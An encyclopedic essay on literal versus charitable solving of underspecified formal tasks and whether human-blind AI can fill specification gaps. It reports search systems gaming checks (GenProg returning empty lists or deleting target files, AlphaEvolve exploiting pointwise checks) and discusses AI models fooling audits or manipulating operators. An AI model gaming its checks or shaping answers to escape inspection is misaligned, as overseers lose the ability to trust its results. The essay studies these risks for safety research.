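# Literal and charitable solving of underspecified formal tasks

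## Formal tasks, their gaps and the dilemma they pose

A formal specification states a task in a language precise enough for a machine to check whether an answer satisfies it. Engineers write formal specifications for programs and circuits, and mathematicians write them for theorems they want a computer to prove. An answer can pass the check without being what the author (the person or group who wrote the specification and wants the task done) wanted. When the text doesn't match the author's purpose, a solver (any program or AI system that searches for answers) can follow the text alone or try to follow the purpose. AI safety researchers disagree about which is better, and about whether a system that its designers have deliberately kept ignorant of people can do the second at all.

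### Proof tasks and program tasks

In a proof task, the specification is a theorem and the answer is a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Each unproved theorem ends in a placeholder, which the solver replaces with a proof. The proof counts as correct if and only if the Lean kernel, the component that checks proofs, accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that this guarantee covers only the formal statement, not whether the statement matches the intended problem.

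In a program task, the specification relates inputs to outputs, and the answer is a program or, for a single input, an output. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents an experimental language in which people write only specifications and a language model writes the code. To ask for the maximum of a non-empty list, the programmer writes two constraints: the result is an element of the list, and no element is larger than it. The model writes code to find the maximum and a proof that the code meets the constraints, and a separate verifier checks the proof.

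### Accepted set, intended set and gap

The accepted set consists of all answers that satisfy the specification as written. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing gave a general form of this idea in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (1990). She defines a specification language as having three parts: a set of well-formed sentences, a set of objects that the sentences can describe, and a relation that fixes which objects satisfy which sentence. The objects that satisfy a sentence are its accepted set, which Wing calls the "specificand set". In a well-defined language each sentence has exactly one such set, so a formal specification is never ambiguous in itself. Any ambiguity arises when the author turns an idea into text.

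The intended set contains every answer the author would accept as doing the task. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* that this set usually has more than one member, since there are many ways to do the same thing and users tolerate harmless extras. They add that no program can test whether an answer belongs to the set, because only the user knows what it contains.

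If *A* is the accepted set and *I* is the intended set, the gap is *A* ∖ *I*, the set of answers that pass the check but that the author would reject.

A specification can also be too strict and reject answers the author would have welcomed. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows both errors on one small task: return the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the element before it, or −1 if there is no such index. The formula that a language model produced most often has a gap, because it allows −1 for every list, including lists that contain such an index. Another formula is too strict, because it requires the index to exist and so rejects −1 for a list already in order, where −1 is the right answer. The paper calls the first formula "complete but unsound" and the second "sound but incomplete", but *Intent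 Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the same two words in the opposite senses, so they are best avoided. An author whose specification is too strict loses good answers and in the extreme case gets none, which is at least hard to overlook. The dilemma below concerns only gaps, which allow a wrong answer to be certified as correct.

### A sorting task with a gap

Suppose an author wants to sort the list [3, 1, 2] but writes a specification that requires only that the output be a list of numbers in ascending order. The empty list passes because it has no two elements out of order. The list [1, 1, 2] also passes because the specification allows equal neighbours. The accepted set is infinite, but the intended set contains only [1, 2, 3]. The gap is the set of all accepted lists other than [1, 2, 3].

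The author forgot to require that the output be a permutation of the input, with the same elements occurring the same number of times. Careful definitions include this requirement. For example, *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm as a function whose output, for every list, is sorted and a permutation of the input.

Lahiri reports that expert reviewers missed a similar slip, elementary as it looks. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both inputs, and it forbade repeats. The reviewers labelled it "strong", although the empty list satisfies it whatever the inputs are. An automated test that checks whether a specification rejects altered outputs exposed the fault, and changing one "only if" to "if and only if" fixed it.

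### Where gaps come from

The sorting specification lacks a condition. Wing regards some omissions as unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every situation in which a system will run. Others come from conventions so familiar to experts that they never write them down. In his list of open questions, the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, must contain a pair, one number from each set, whose sum is composite. Green meant the question for large *N*, but an early Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* covered every *N* from 1 upwards. At *N* = 1 the only possible sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which is prime, so a solver allowed to either prove or refute the statement could have refuted it in one line without answering Green's question.

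Terms with several conventional meanings create another kind of gap. In Lahiri's example, to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A reading of an incomplete or ambiguous specification is one of the precise meanings it could have. Formalising the phrase requires choosing a reading, which may not be the one its author intended. For instance, Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so a theorem about "all positive integers" gains an extra case if its writer forgets to exclude zero. Agreement among solvers does not show that they have found the right reading. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models for a script to copy a file from one path to another using Ansible, a tool for configuring remote computers from a central one. They meant a copy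 made on the remote machine, but all six models wrote scripts that copied the file from the central computer to the remote one.

Sometimes the author, or somebody who passed the problem on, misstates it. Between a 1968 paper and a 1969 paper by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a condition on the number of colours needed for parts of an infinite graph changed from "at most" a certain value to exactly that value, and the altered question has trivial solutions. Erdős Problem 728 was harder because nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, had proved one version of the problem. Participants in an online forum then decided which version they thought Erdős had intended, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended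 to it. If a misstatement is bad enough, the accepted set and the intended set do not overlap, so no accepted answer will satisfy the author. A solver can then help only by departing from the text or reporting the fault.

Authors also leave questions open on purpose. Wing gives the usual reason, that the implementer should be free to choose among algorithms and data structures. A University of Texas course text, *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, lets two entries with the same key come out in either order. Such freedom creates a gap only when the author meant "any sensible choice" but the text permits any choice at all. In Djinnlang, the specification must fix exactly one output for each input but leaves speed to the model. Henniger and colleagues concede that a model could use this freedom to write code that is intentionally slow on some inputs.

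*Formal Conjectures* gives some idea of how often different kinds of error occur, at least in mathematics. Of the 291 faulty formal statements that its contributors corrected, 252 mistranslated an informal statement that was accurate and explicit. Another 23 came from unstated conventions and 16 from errors in the source. These categories cut across the four sources of gaps, and the count includes statements that were too strict. Still, the count suggests that in mathematics the missing information is usually in an existing text, and a solver that could read that text would not have to guess at anyone's unstated intentions.

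### Literal, charitable, restricted and blind

A literal solver returns any member of the accepted set, chosen by a criterion that ignores what the author wanted, such as length, amount of computation or order of search. On the sorting task, a literal solver that picks the shortest output returns the empty list, while one that happens to start with rearrangements of the input returns [1, 2, 3].

A charitable solver fills gaps as the author would have filled them. People do this routinely. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a selection of open Erdős problems, found several candidate questions in some of the problems and in each case picked the one that best captured the problem's "spirit", usually the hardest. To do the same, a machine seems to need an author model, meaning information inside the solver that lets it predict what an author wants, writes, omits or would approve.

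A domain-restricted AI is confined to one field of problems, such as mathematics or engineering. A human-blind AI is designed to hold as little information about people as possible. A domain-restricted AI is not necessarily human-blind. For example, a theorem prover trained on mathematicians' papers works only in mathematics, but it could have learned from those papers how mathematicians write and what they leave out.

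The wish for a human-blind solver comes from concern about very capable AI. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, called for more research on systems that do not model people, arguing that humans could audit such systems more independently and that their faults would be less dangerous. Such a system might prove theorems or work out atomically precise manufacturing. Before it started, humans, or other systems without models of humans, would have to turn each useful goal into a well-specified task that makes no reference to people. Kumar and Garrabrant granted that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans.

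### The dilemma

This concession leads to a dilemma for human-blind AI. The dilemma has no canonical text, so the version here is pieced together from a debate that began with Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 essay and continued in scattered posts and exchanges. Its premises are as follows.

1. Useful formal specifications have gaps. *Defenders of literal solving deny this for well-chosen technical tasks, where they expect authors to close the gaps before the solver starts.*
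2. A solver fills a gap either without regard to the author or as the author would. *Defenders of default rules deny this. A default rule is a rule fixed before the task arrives that determines what to do where the specification is incomplete or ambiguous, and they hold that a conservative one is a third option.*
3. A solver that fills gaps without regard to the author exploits them. *Defenders of literal solving also dispute this premise, in so far as it implies serious harm: an author who sees a bad answer can repair the text and try again.*
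4. A solver that fills gaps as the author would needs an author model. *Those who hold that only author modelling can fill gaps insist on this premise, on the strength of an argument from information by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. They deny none of the four.*

Therefore a human-blind AI is either unreliable or not human-blind after all.

The word "exploits" in premise 3 doesn't imply cunning. Leaving out a condition tends to make a task easier, and a search that stops at the easiest passing answer will tend to find one that the missing condition would have ruled out. For example, the empty list takes no work to produce, whereas [1, 2, 3] takes some.

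The conclusion also depends on how large an author model the solver needs. A human-blind AI holds as little information about people as possible, but that may still be some, and Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. For the sorting task, it would be enough to know that people who ask for a sorted list want their own numbers back. If facts like this fill most gaps, a solver could know them and remain human-blind in every respect that matters for safety. The dilemma stands if the solver needs a detailed picture of what particular authors want and would approve.

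## The case for solving the specification as written

Defenders of literal solving propose that people write down what they want and the solver finds an answer that satisfies the text. If the answer is wrong, people change the text. The solver doesn't need to know anything about its users, so its designers can give it as little information about people as they like. Specifications can be imperfect, as long as people are better placed than the solver to fill the gaps and a solver able to fill them would be more dangerous than the gaps.

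The claim about danger rests largely on a 2019 essay in which Kumar and Garrabrant give six reasons for caution about AI systems that model humans. They don't explicitly defend literal solving, but a literal solver is the simplest kind of system that doesn't model humans.

### Six reasons to keep people out of the solver

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving a plan after a short look. They use "human model" to mean a model that predicts the judgement. Their first reason, the loss of independent audits, follows from the difference between what people want and how they judge it.

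Suppose engineers ask an AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They don't fully trust it, so they first run it in a sandbox (a closed environment) on data for an invented city, then for stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the engineers should build one of these designs depends on whether the AI models humans.

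For example, suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of good designs and 20% of bad ones. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about the engineers, they approve 45 good designs and 10 bad ones out of every 100, so the probability that an approved design is good is 45/55, or about 82%. If the AI also has an accurate model of the engineers and adjusts every design, good or bad, until it will pass, they approve all 100, and the probability stays at the original 50%. It falls further if bad designs that look good are easier to produce than good designs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past tests, whose score is weaker evidence of knowing the subject than the score of a student who learned the material.

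Proponents of this argument raise an objection to it themselves. Engineers who dislike a design will debug the AI and run it again, and over many rounds this process also favours designs that fool them, even if the AI has no model of people. They answer that this pressure is weaker because it acts only once per audit, whereas an AI that models people can apply it to every candidate it considers. A team of engineers might reject twenty designs in a year, while a search might discard millions in an hour. This answer is convincing for a process with twenty rounds, but less so for one with thousands.

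The second reason is that developers might encode values incorrectly. They might mean to build an AI for one bounded task and mistakenly build one that pursues an objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that objective to be about abstract puzzles rather than human preferences. In their toy case, the developers get a plus or minus sign wrong, which would make a system built around human preferences work to frustrate those preferences.

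The third concern is manipulation. A good model of human psychology helps a faulty system predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, which in turn helps it break into secure computers, hide its activity or mislead its operators. According to the essay, only a small change would turn accurate modelling of humans into manipulation.

The fourth reason is the risk of threats from outsiders. If an AI accurately encodes its owners' values and cares about satisfying them, a hostile party can gain by threatening what it values. That party has no such leverage over a theorem prover that cares about nothing human.

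The last two reasons depend on how closely a model of a person resembles a person. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A detailed enough model might share whatever makes humans matter morally, such as the capacity for pain. Modelling people might also produce unexpected agents, because people pursue goals and a search for a good predictor of them may turn up a program that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling humans raises this risk only a little.

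Some of the six reasons matter more than others for a solver of formal tasks. Audits and manipulation matter wherever people must judge a capable system's answers. Threats matter only if the system cares about human values, and mind crime only if it simulates people in some detail. In 2021, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discussed how widely the concern applies. The 2019 essay advises developers to decide early whether to model humans, arguing that human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all.

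### STEM AI and Drexler's specialists

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan in this spirit, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which reveal some of a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing else. Such a model would have little information beyond the problem it was given. Hubinger expects it to be much less able to trick people than a model with a detailed picture of human behaviour.

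Hubinger doesn't think ignorance of people is enough to make STEM AI safe. In the limit, the best solvers of STEM problems would probably still have goals that put them at odds with humans, since resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. The plan therefore depends on training never producing such a solver in practice, which Hubinger thinks may be easier to ensure without human models. Checking that the model considers only its own field isn't enough either, because it could still create another model that considers everything else. STEM AI might bring large benefits through, for example, protein folding or nanotechnology, but it could not help researchers align other AI systems with people, because its safety depends on not thinking about people at all.

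In 2020 Hubinger also left open how well machine learning would do on hard STEM problems. It has since done well, but not in a way that vindicates STEM AI. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and improved on the best known solutions to several. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and a fixed scoring program ranks the results. Because the language model learned from human writing, AlphaEvolve is far from human-blind.

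The earlier *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) describes in more detail how developers might keep a powerful solver ignorant. Drexler assumes that AI systems can already build better AI systems and that nobody can read what these contain. Developers would ask one of them for the most compact program (the one with the minimum description length, or MDL) that can still learn a wide range of subjects. Such a program would leave out whatever it could learn later. A vocabulary, for example, takes up space, is easy to teach, and can't be guessed from first principles, since logic doesn't favour English over Chinese. Developers would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner one speciality each, such as computer architecture or the design of hypersonic aircraft, and leave out language and politics. Each specialist could start every task from the same stored state, so that it never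 builds up a picture of the world from the tasks it receives.

Somebody still has to turn a customer's wishes into a task, and Drexler's appendix on engineering describes how. An outer program, the "chat-and-sketch-bot", converses with the user and has access to the user's language and preference settings. It passes diagrams and tables of performance criteria to a specification generator, which writes a formal and essentially physical description of the task and flags requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet. Inner specialists then generate designs, test them in simulation and score them. The outer programs do no engineering. The system therefore uses some knowledge of the user, but only in a component whose mistakes end up in a written specification, where people can find them before the solver starts. Drexler concedes that developers could combine harmless specialists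 into a dangerous system, and that no sharp line separates circuit design from strategic planning.

### The repair loop

Literal solving relies on a loop to improve the initial specification. The solver returns an answer and people inspect it. If it isn't what they intended, they add a condition that excludes it and run the solver again.

Suppose an author wants to sort [3, 1, 2] but asks only for a list in ascending order. The solver works with whole numbers from 0 upwards and returns the shortest list that meets the specification, breaking ties by the smallest sum.

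| Round | Condition the author adds | Answer for [3, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The output is in ascending order (equal neighbours allowed) | [ ] |
| 2 | The output is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| 3 | Every number in the output occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| 4 | Every number in the input occurs in the output | [1, 2, 3] |

After the fourth round, the author has the right answer for one input and might stop. But given [2, 1, 2], the solver with the same four conditions returns [1, 1, 2], because no condition specifies how often each number must occur. The author still has to add the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input.

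Each wrong answer in the table points to the missing condition. [0, 0, 0] passes because nothing in the specification ties the output's numbers to the input's, and anyone who reads it can see that. A charitable solver might return [1, 2] for [2, 1, 2] because it predicts that the author dislikes duplicates. The specification doesn't explain that mistake, so the author would have to examine the solver's assumptions about them, and correcting those could change the answers to unrelated tasks. Adding a condition to a specification affects only that specification, and it works for every solver that later reads it.

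Literal failures are also easy to reproduce, at least when the solver is deterministic. Drexler mentions consistent behaviour and easier debugging as side benefits of restarting from a fixed state. AlphaEvolve involves chance, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a run harder to repeat. Even so, a wrong answer is still evidence, because anyone can run the check on the empty list and see that it passes.

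Bérczi (2026) applied this loop in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*. He used AlphaEvolve to search for a rule that assigns values to the singular points of a geometric shape so that the values keep falling as a standard procedure smooths the shape. Some early candidates "cheated" by using signals that changed with time, such as a count of by-products the procedure had created. Bérczi restricted what the candidates could read and added a test to check that identical inputs gave identical outputs. Whenever a candidate passed too easily, he added harder cases. He also corrected his first score, which was too strict because it required the values to fall at every step. When he found a counterexample to a conjecture based on one successful candidate, he extended the test set from 71 cases to 100 and obtained a new candidate that passed them all.

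It took roughly eleven experiments, and redesigning the test cases and scoring took more of his time than anything else. So the loop worked for an expert who knew what he wanted and kept checking how perfect scores were achieved. AlphaEvolve's language model had presumably also learned a good deal about what mathematicians want, but that didn't prevent the cheating, because the scoring program alone determined which candidates survived.

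### Why optimisation finds the gap

Suppose a specification accepts 1,000 answers and the author would reject just one of them. A solver that picks at random returns the bad answer 0.1% of the time. A solver that returns the cheapest answer, whether that means the shortest, the lightest or the quickest to find, returns the bad one every time if it happens to be the cheapest. Writing *c* for cost, *A* for the accepted set and *I* for the intended set, and leaving ties aside, the second solver errs exactly when

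min *c*(*x*) over *A* ∖ *I* < min *c*(*x*) over *I*.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the gap. One bad answer in a million does as much harm as one in two if it is the easiest to produce.

Most real searches fall between random choice and perfect optimisation. Suppose a solver draws *n* answers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that scores best. If the bad answer scores best of the 1,000 possible answers, the solver returns it with probability 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 10% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. The same specification can therefore work well with a weak solver and fail with a strong one.

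Optimisation can do extra harm because meeting a forgotten condition, like the one in the sorting task, often worsens an answer's score. If scores were unrelated to what authors want, the one bad answer would score best in only one such task in 1,000, and optimisation would do no extra harm.

Program repair offers a case that matches the sorting example almost exactly. GenProg, a system from the early 2010s, makes random changes to a faulty program and keeps the versions that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether its output was in order. GenProg passed the tests by making the program always return an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched certain target files.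 One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and every other candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Each time, the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour, so these cases support the repair loop as well as the warning.

One bad answer in 1,000 is also a generous assumption. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two later repair systems on 69 real defects in eight open-source programs. For most of the programs, wrong patches that passed every test outnumbered correct ones by hundreds or even a thousand to one. At that ratio, a random choice among the passing patches also fails almost every time. More conditions do shrink the gap. The ratio was only tens to one for the exception, the implementation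 of the programming language PHP, which came with at least ten times as many tests as any other program.

Long and Rinard nevertheless concluded that repair systems must use information beyond the tests. Of the 19 defects with a correct patch in the search space, a system with hand-written priorities found a correct patch first for 11, and a system that had learned from successful human patches did so for 15. This is a problem for defenders of literal solving, because knowledge of how people write patches is a modest model of the author. They can point out that Long and Rinard also recommend stronger tests and explicit specifications, and that a handful of tests is a much weaker specification than a formula covering every input.

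The problem has persisted since GenProg. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), 17 of the 51 patches that passed the new tool's check broke some of the program's intended behavior. The problem also occurs in mathematics, where Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit checks that tested a property such as positivity only at separate points when the problem required it everywhere.

### Failures that nobody notices

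The repair loop starts only when somebody sees that an answer is wrong. The expert reviewers in Lahiri's example missed the gap when they read the specification, but they would almost certainly have noticed the error if a solver had returned an empty list for two lists with elements in common. For gaps of this kind, running a literal solver may be a better test of a specification than reading it.

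Flaws in engineering answers vary more in how easy they are to spot, as cases in Lehman and colleagues show. One search produced a lens system twice as good as the best previous designs. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick, an obvious flaw. Another search looked for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. Its high scores delighted the experimenters until an expert in seismic data told them that anyone with the slightest experience would reject the layouts.

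In a third search, in 1997, Robert Feldt looked for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, which made him suspicious because he thought the problem was hard. He traced the scores to an arithmetic overflow, in which a force too large for the computer to store sometimes came out as zero. The software was braking the simulated aircraft with enormous force, but the simulator recorded a gentle stop. Feldt would have had less reason to look if the same fault had produced moderately good scores after a week of searching.

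Sometimes people notice the failures and lose patience. In one case, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their model, but the search then produced a result that violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

None of these flaws was very subtle. Suppose engineers specify a hypersonic aircraft by its weight, drag, strength and peak temperature, but forget the wear caused by repeated heating and cooling. An optimising solver makes every part as thin as the specification allows. The design looks competent and passes simulation, which tests only what the specification lists, but the aircraft cracks after a few hundred flights. The inspectors had little chance of catching this, since people tend to inspect for failures they have thought of, and they would have written those into the specification. Further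 rounds of the loop don't help much either, because they remove only the flaws that people can see. A design that finally passes is either sound or wrong in a way that its inspectors miss.

Defenders have a good reply to part of this objection. A human-blind solver doesn't tailor its flaws to escape inspection. The thin parts are thin to save weight, so a fatigue test by a second team or a prototype flight without passengers has the usual chance of exposing them. A solver with a detailed model of the engineers could predict which tests they would run, and if it went wrong, its flaws could end up where nobody would test. On this view, hidden flaws are a reason for more independent checking, which works best when the solver knows nothing about the checkers.

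That answers the charge that literal solving is worse than charitable solving with a detailed author model. It doesn't show that people will find the flaw before it hurts someone. When a team can run software a thousand times before release, it has time to find the flaw. A transit system is harder because its first full test is the day the city starts to use it. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that people can hardly specify a transit system without describing the passengers.

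## The case that filling gaps requires a model of the author

People can repair a specification only where they notice that something is missing. The machine would have to supply any other missing conditions itself, which Kumar and Garrabrant concede is hard to imagine without a model of humans (*Thoughts on Human Models*, "Specification Competitiveness / Do What I Mean"). They note that the fragility of explicit specifications is one reason researchers have moved towards vaguer, higher-level instructions that leave the machine to work out exactly what to do. They add that some tasks may call for copying parts of human thinking, which may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

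They present this as an open difficulty. In a reply to the essay, Rohin Shah argued that it is unavoidable.

### Shah's argument from information

Shah starts from all the behaviours or goals an AI system could have. People want only a few of them, so something has to narrow the set. He measures the narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities.

If the output of the sorting task can be any list of up to three digits, there are 1,111 possible outputs, and picking out [1, 2, 3] takes log₂ 1,111, or about 10.1 bits. The condition "in ascending order" leaves 286 lists and so supplies about 2 bits. The author can write down the other 8, as she does when she adds that the output must be a permutation of the input, or the solver can already have them. If neither happens, the solver chooses by its own criterion, such as the length of the answer.

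According to Shah, the most useful AI systems will be those that get the most bits of information about what people want, interpret them correctly, and behave reasonably where they are still uncertain. A system that interprets them incorrectly can mistake weak evidence for a complete instruction. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, so it can model them even if its designers never built an explicit human model. All the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant list would then apply. To avoid them, designers would have to give the system fewer bits, which would limit its usefulness. Shah compares Apple's voice assistant Siri, which he guessed ran on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

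Shah also doubts that developers could accept the loss. Those who gave up human models would fall behind those who kept them, unless strong international coordination restrained everyone or one group had a very large lead. That group would then have to use its AI to stop others from building dangerous systems, although the AI could not consider how society would respond to its actions. The group would have to rely on plans devised by people, perhaps built around a powerful new technology. Shah concludes that researchers should accept human models in AI systems and learn to deal with them. He thinks the argument about independent audits counts only slightly against this.

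Shah's step from "many bits about what people want" to "understands people very well" is weaker than it looks, because the number of bits depends on what the solver is assumed to know already. A program that sorts lists of three digits must give the right output for each of 1,000 inputs. If any of the 1,000 lists could be the output for any input, specifying the sorting program takes nearly 10,000 bits. But the instruction "return the input's own elements in ascending order" has 50 characters, which take 400 bits in an ordinary text file. A solver that understands it needs to know some English and what a list is, but hardly anything about the person who wrote it. The step is much more convincing for a task such as designing a transit system, where no short instruction covers everything passengers and residents care about.

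Shah allows that tools working from clear formal specifications might be an exception, though he expects their usefulness to be limited. For formal tasks, the disagreement is about how much of the missing information authors can put into the text before the work becomes too much for them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, state a related claim mathematically. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, and an agent maximises a stand-in for them. The mutual information between the two measures how much the stand-in reveals about the true preferences. If the designer conveys her preferences in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least as many bits as this mutual information. Marklund and colleagues argue that, for a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment, a safe stand-in would need prohibitively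 many bits.

This supports Shah's claim that there are many bits. It also poses a difficulty for charitable solving, because the argument covers objectives that a machine learns from people's choices as well as objectives that people write in code, so an author model that yields one fixed objective would also fall short. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities as a remedy. Their result assumes an agent whose actions could lead to a vast range of outcomes, most of them far worse than the present, so it applies less strongly to a solver that only returns a proof.

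### How hearers recover what speakers leave out

People fill gaps in each other's words all the time. The philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how they do it in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell. But her remark would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so he infers that she thinks it is open, or at least may be.

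Under Grice's cooperative principle, each speaker should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. Grice groups more specific maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. Similar expectations apply outside conversation. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice also wanted the scheme to cover attempts to direct other people's actions, which would include specifications.

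To work out what a speaker implied, a hearer uses the ordinary meaning of her words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both of them have all this available. The hearer reasons roughly as follows. She said *p*, and nothing suggests she is being uncooperative. She would be uncooperative unless she thought *q*. She knows I can see this and has done nothing to stop me from thinking *q*, so she means me to think it.

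The same reasoning applies to the sorting task. The author supplied [3, 1, 2] and asked for a list in ascending order. If any ordered list would do, she had no reason to supply an input, so a cooperative author must want the output to depend on it. The solver can infer this without knowing anything about her as an individual, but it has to assume that she had a reason for what she wrote. That assumption alone doesn't settle whether she wants repeated numbers kept.

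Grice admitted that several explanations may fit a remark equally well, which leaves what the speaker implied somewhat indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry describes the more serious problem that his general principles predict too many implications. People who say "some athletes smoke" usually imply that not all athletes do, supposedly because a cooperative speaker would have made the stronger claim if they could. But "several athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim, and hardly anyone who says "some" implies that it is false. Hearers must therefore rely on something else to decide which implications to draw.

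Some philosophers think convention supplies what the literal words leave out. On this view, English speakers use "some" to suggest "not all" because other English speakers do, and children pick up the practice along with the language. If so, a solver could fill many gaps by learning the customs of a field, without reasoning about anyone's intentions. For example, a solver that knew mathematicians usually ask such questions about large *N* would not have stopped at *N* = 1 when given Ben Green's question about pairs with a composite sum. Customs are still facts about people, but about a whole community, and anyone can write them down and inspect them.

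### The rational speech act equations

The Rational Speech Act framework expresses Grice's account in terms of probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the basic version, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. This version has three rules.

A literal listener, *L*₀, goes by the meaning of the words alone:

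*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)

Here *u* is an utterance and *s* is a state, one of the things the speaker might want to convey. *L*₀(*s* | *u*) is the probability that the listener gives to *s* after hearing *u*, and *P*(*s*) is its probability beforehand. The term ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values must be scaled to add up to 1.

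A speaker, *S*₁, chooses words by their effect on the literal listener:

*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(*α* × (log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)))

*S*₁(*u* | *s*) is the probability that a speaker who wants to convey *s* says *u*. She prefers utterances that lead the literal listener to *s* and dislikes those with a high penalty *C*(*u*), such as long ones. The number *α* controls how reliably she picks the best option.

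A pragmatic listener, *L*₁, reasons back from the words to the speaker's reasons for choosing them:

*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

This is Bayes' rule with the speaker's choice of words as the evidence.

Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". After "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of one half. If all words are equally easy to say and *α* = 1, a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third, because "circle" identifies it for certain. A speaker who means the blue square has no such word and says "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. Prior knowledge can reverse this result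 if it makes the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) says that listeners above the literal level "have an internal model of a speaker". That fits premise 4 of the dilemma, but the framework defines these listeners that way, so the quoted claim cannot show that every way of filling gaps needs such a model.

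*(RSA)²* (2025) proves that the pragmatic listener in the basic framework gives zero probability to any interpretation that the literal meaning rules out. A solver built this way would choose only from the accepted set. It could find [1, 2, 3] among the ordered lists, but it could not help when an author misstates a problem so badly that the accepted set contains no intended answer. *(RSA)²* avoids this limit by having the listener also consider which rhetorical strategy, such as irony, the speaker might be using. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) replaces the truth value in the speaker's rule with a value that depends on what the norms of speech allow her to say. Both extensions require the listener to know more about how people talk.

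### Bayes' rule on the sorting task

Suppose a solver receives [3, 1, 2] and the single condition "in order", and considers two kinds of author. One wants the list sorted, and the other wants an empty list. The solver starts out thinking them equally likely. Suppose also that an author who wants sorting writes only "in order" with probability 0.2, and that an author who wants an empty list does so with probability 0.001. Then

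*P*(sorting | "in order") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.995.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. But both likelihoods are facts about authors, and neither the definition of a sorted list nor the specification contains them. A solver without these facts would have no reason to treat the two likelihoods as different, so its answer would stay at 0.5.

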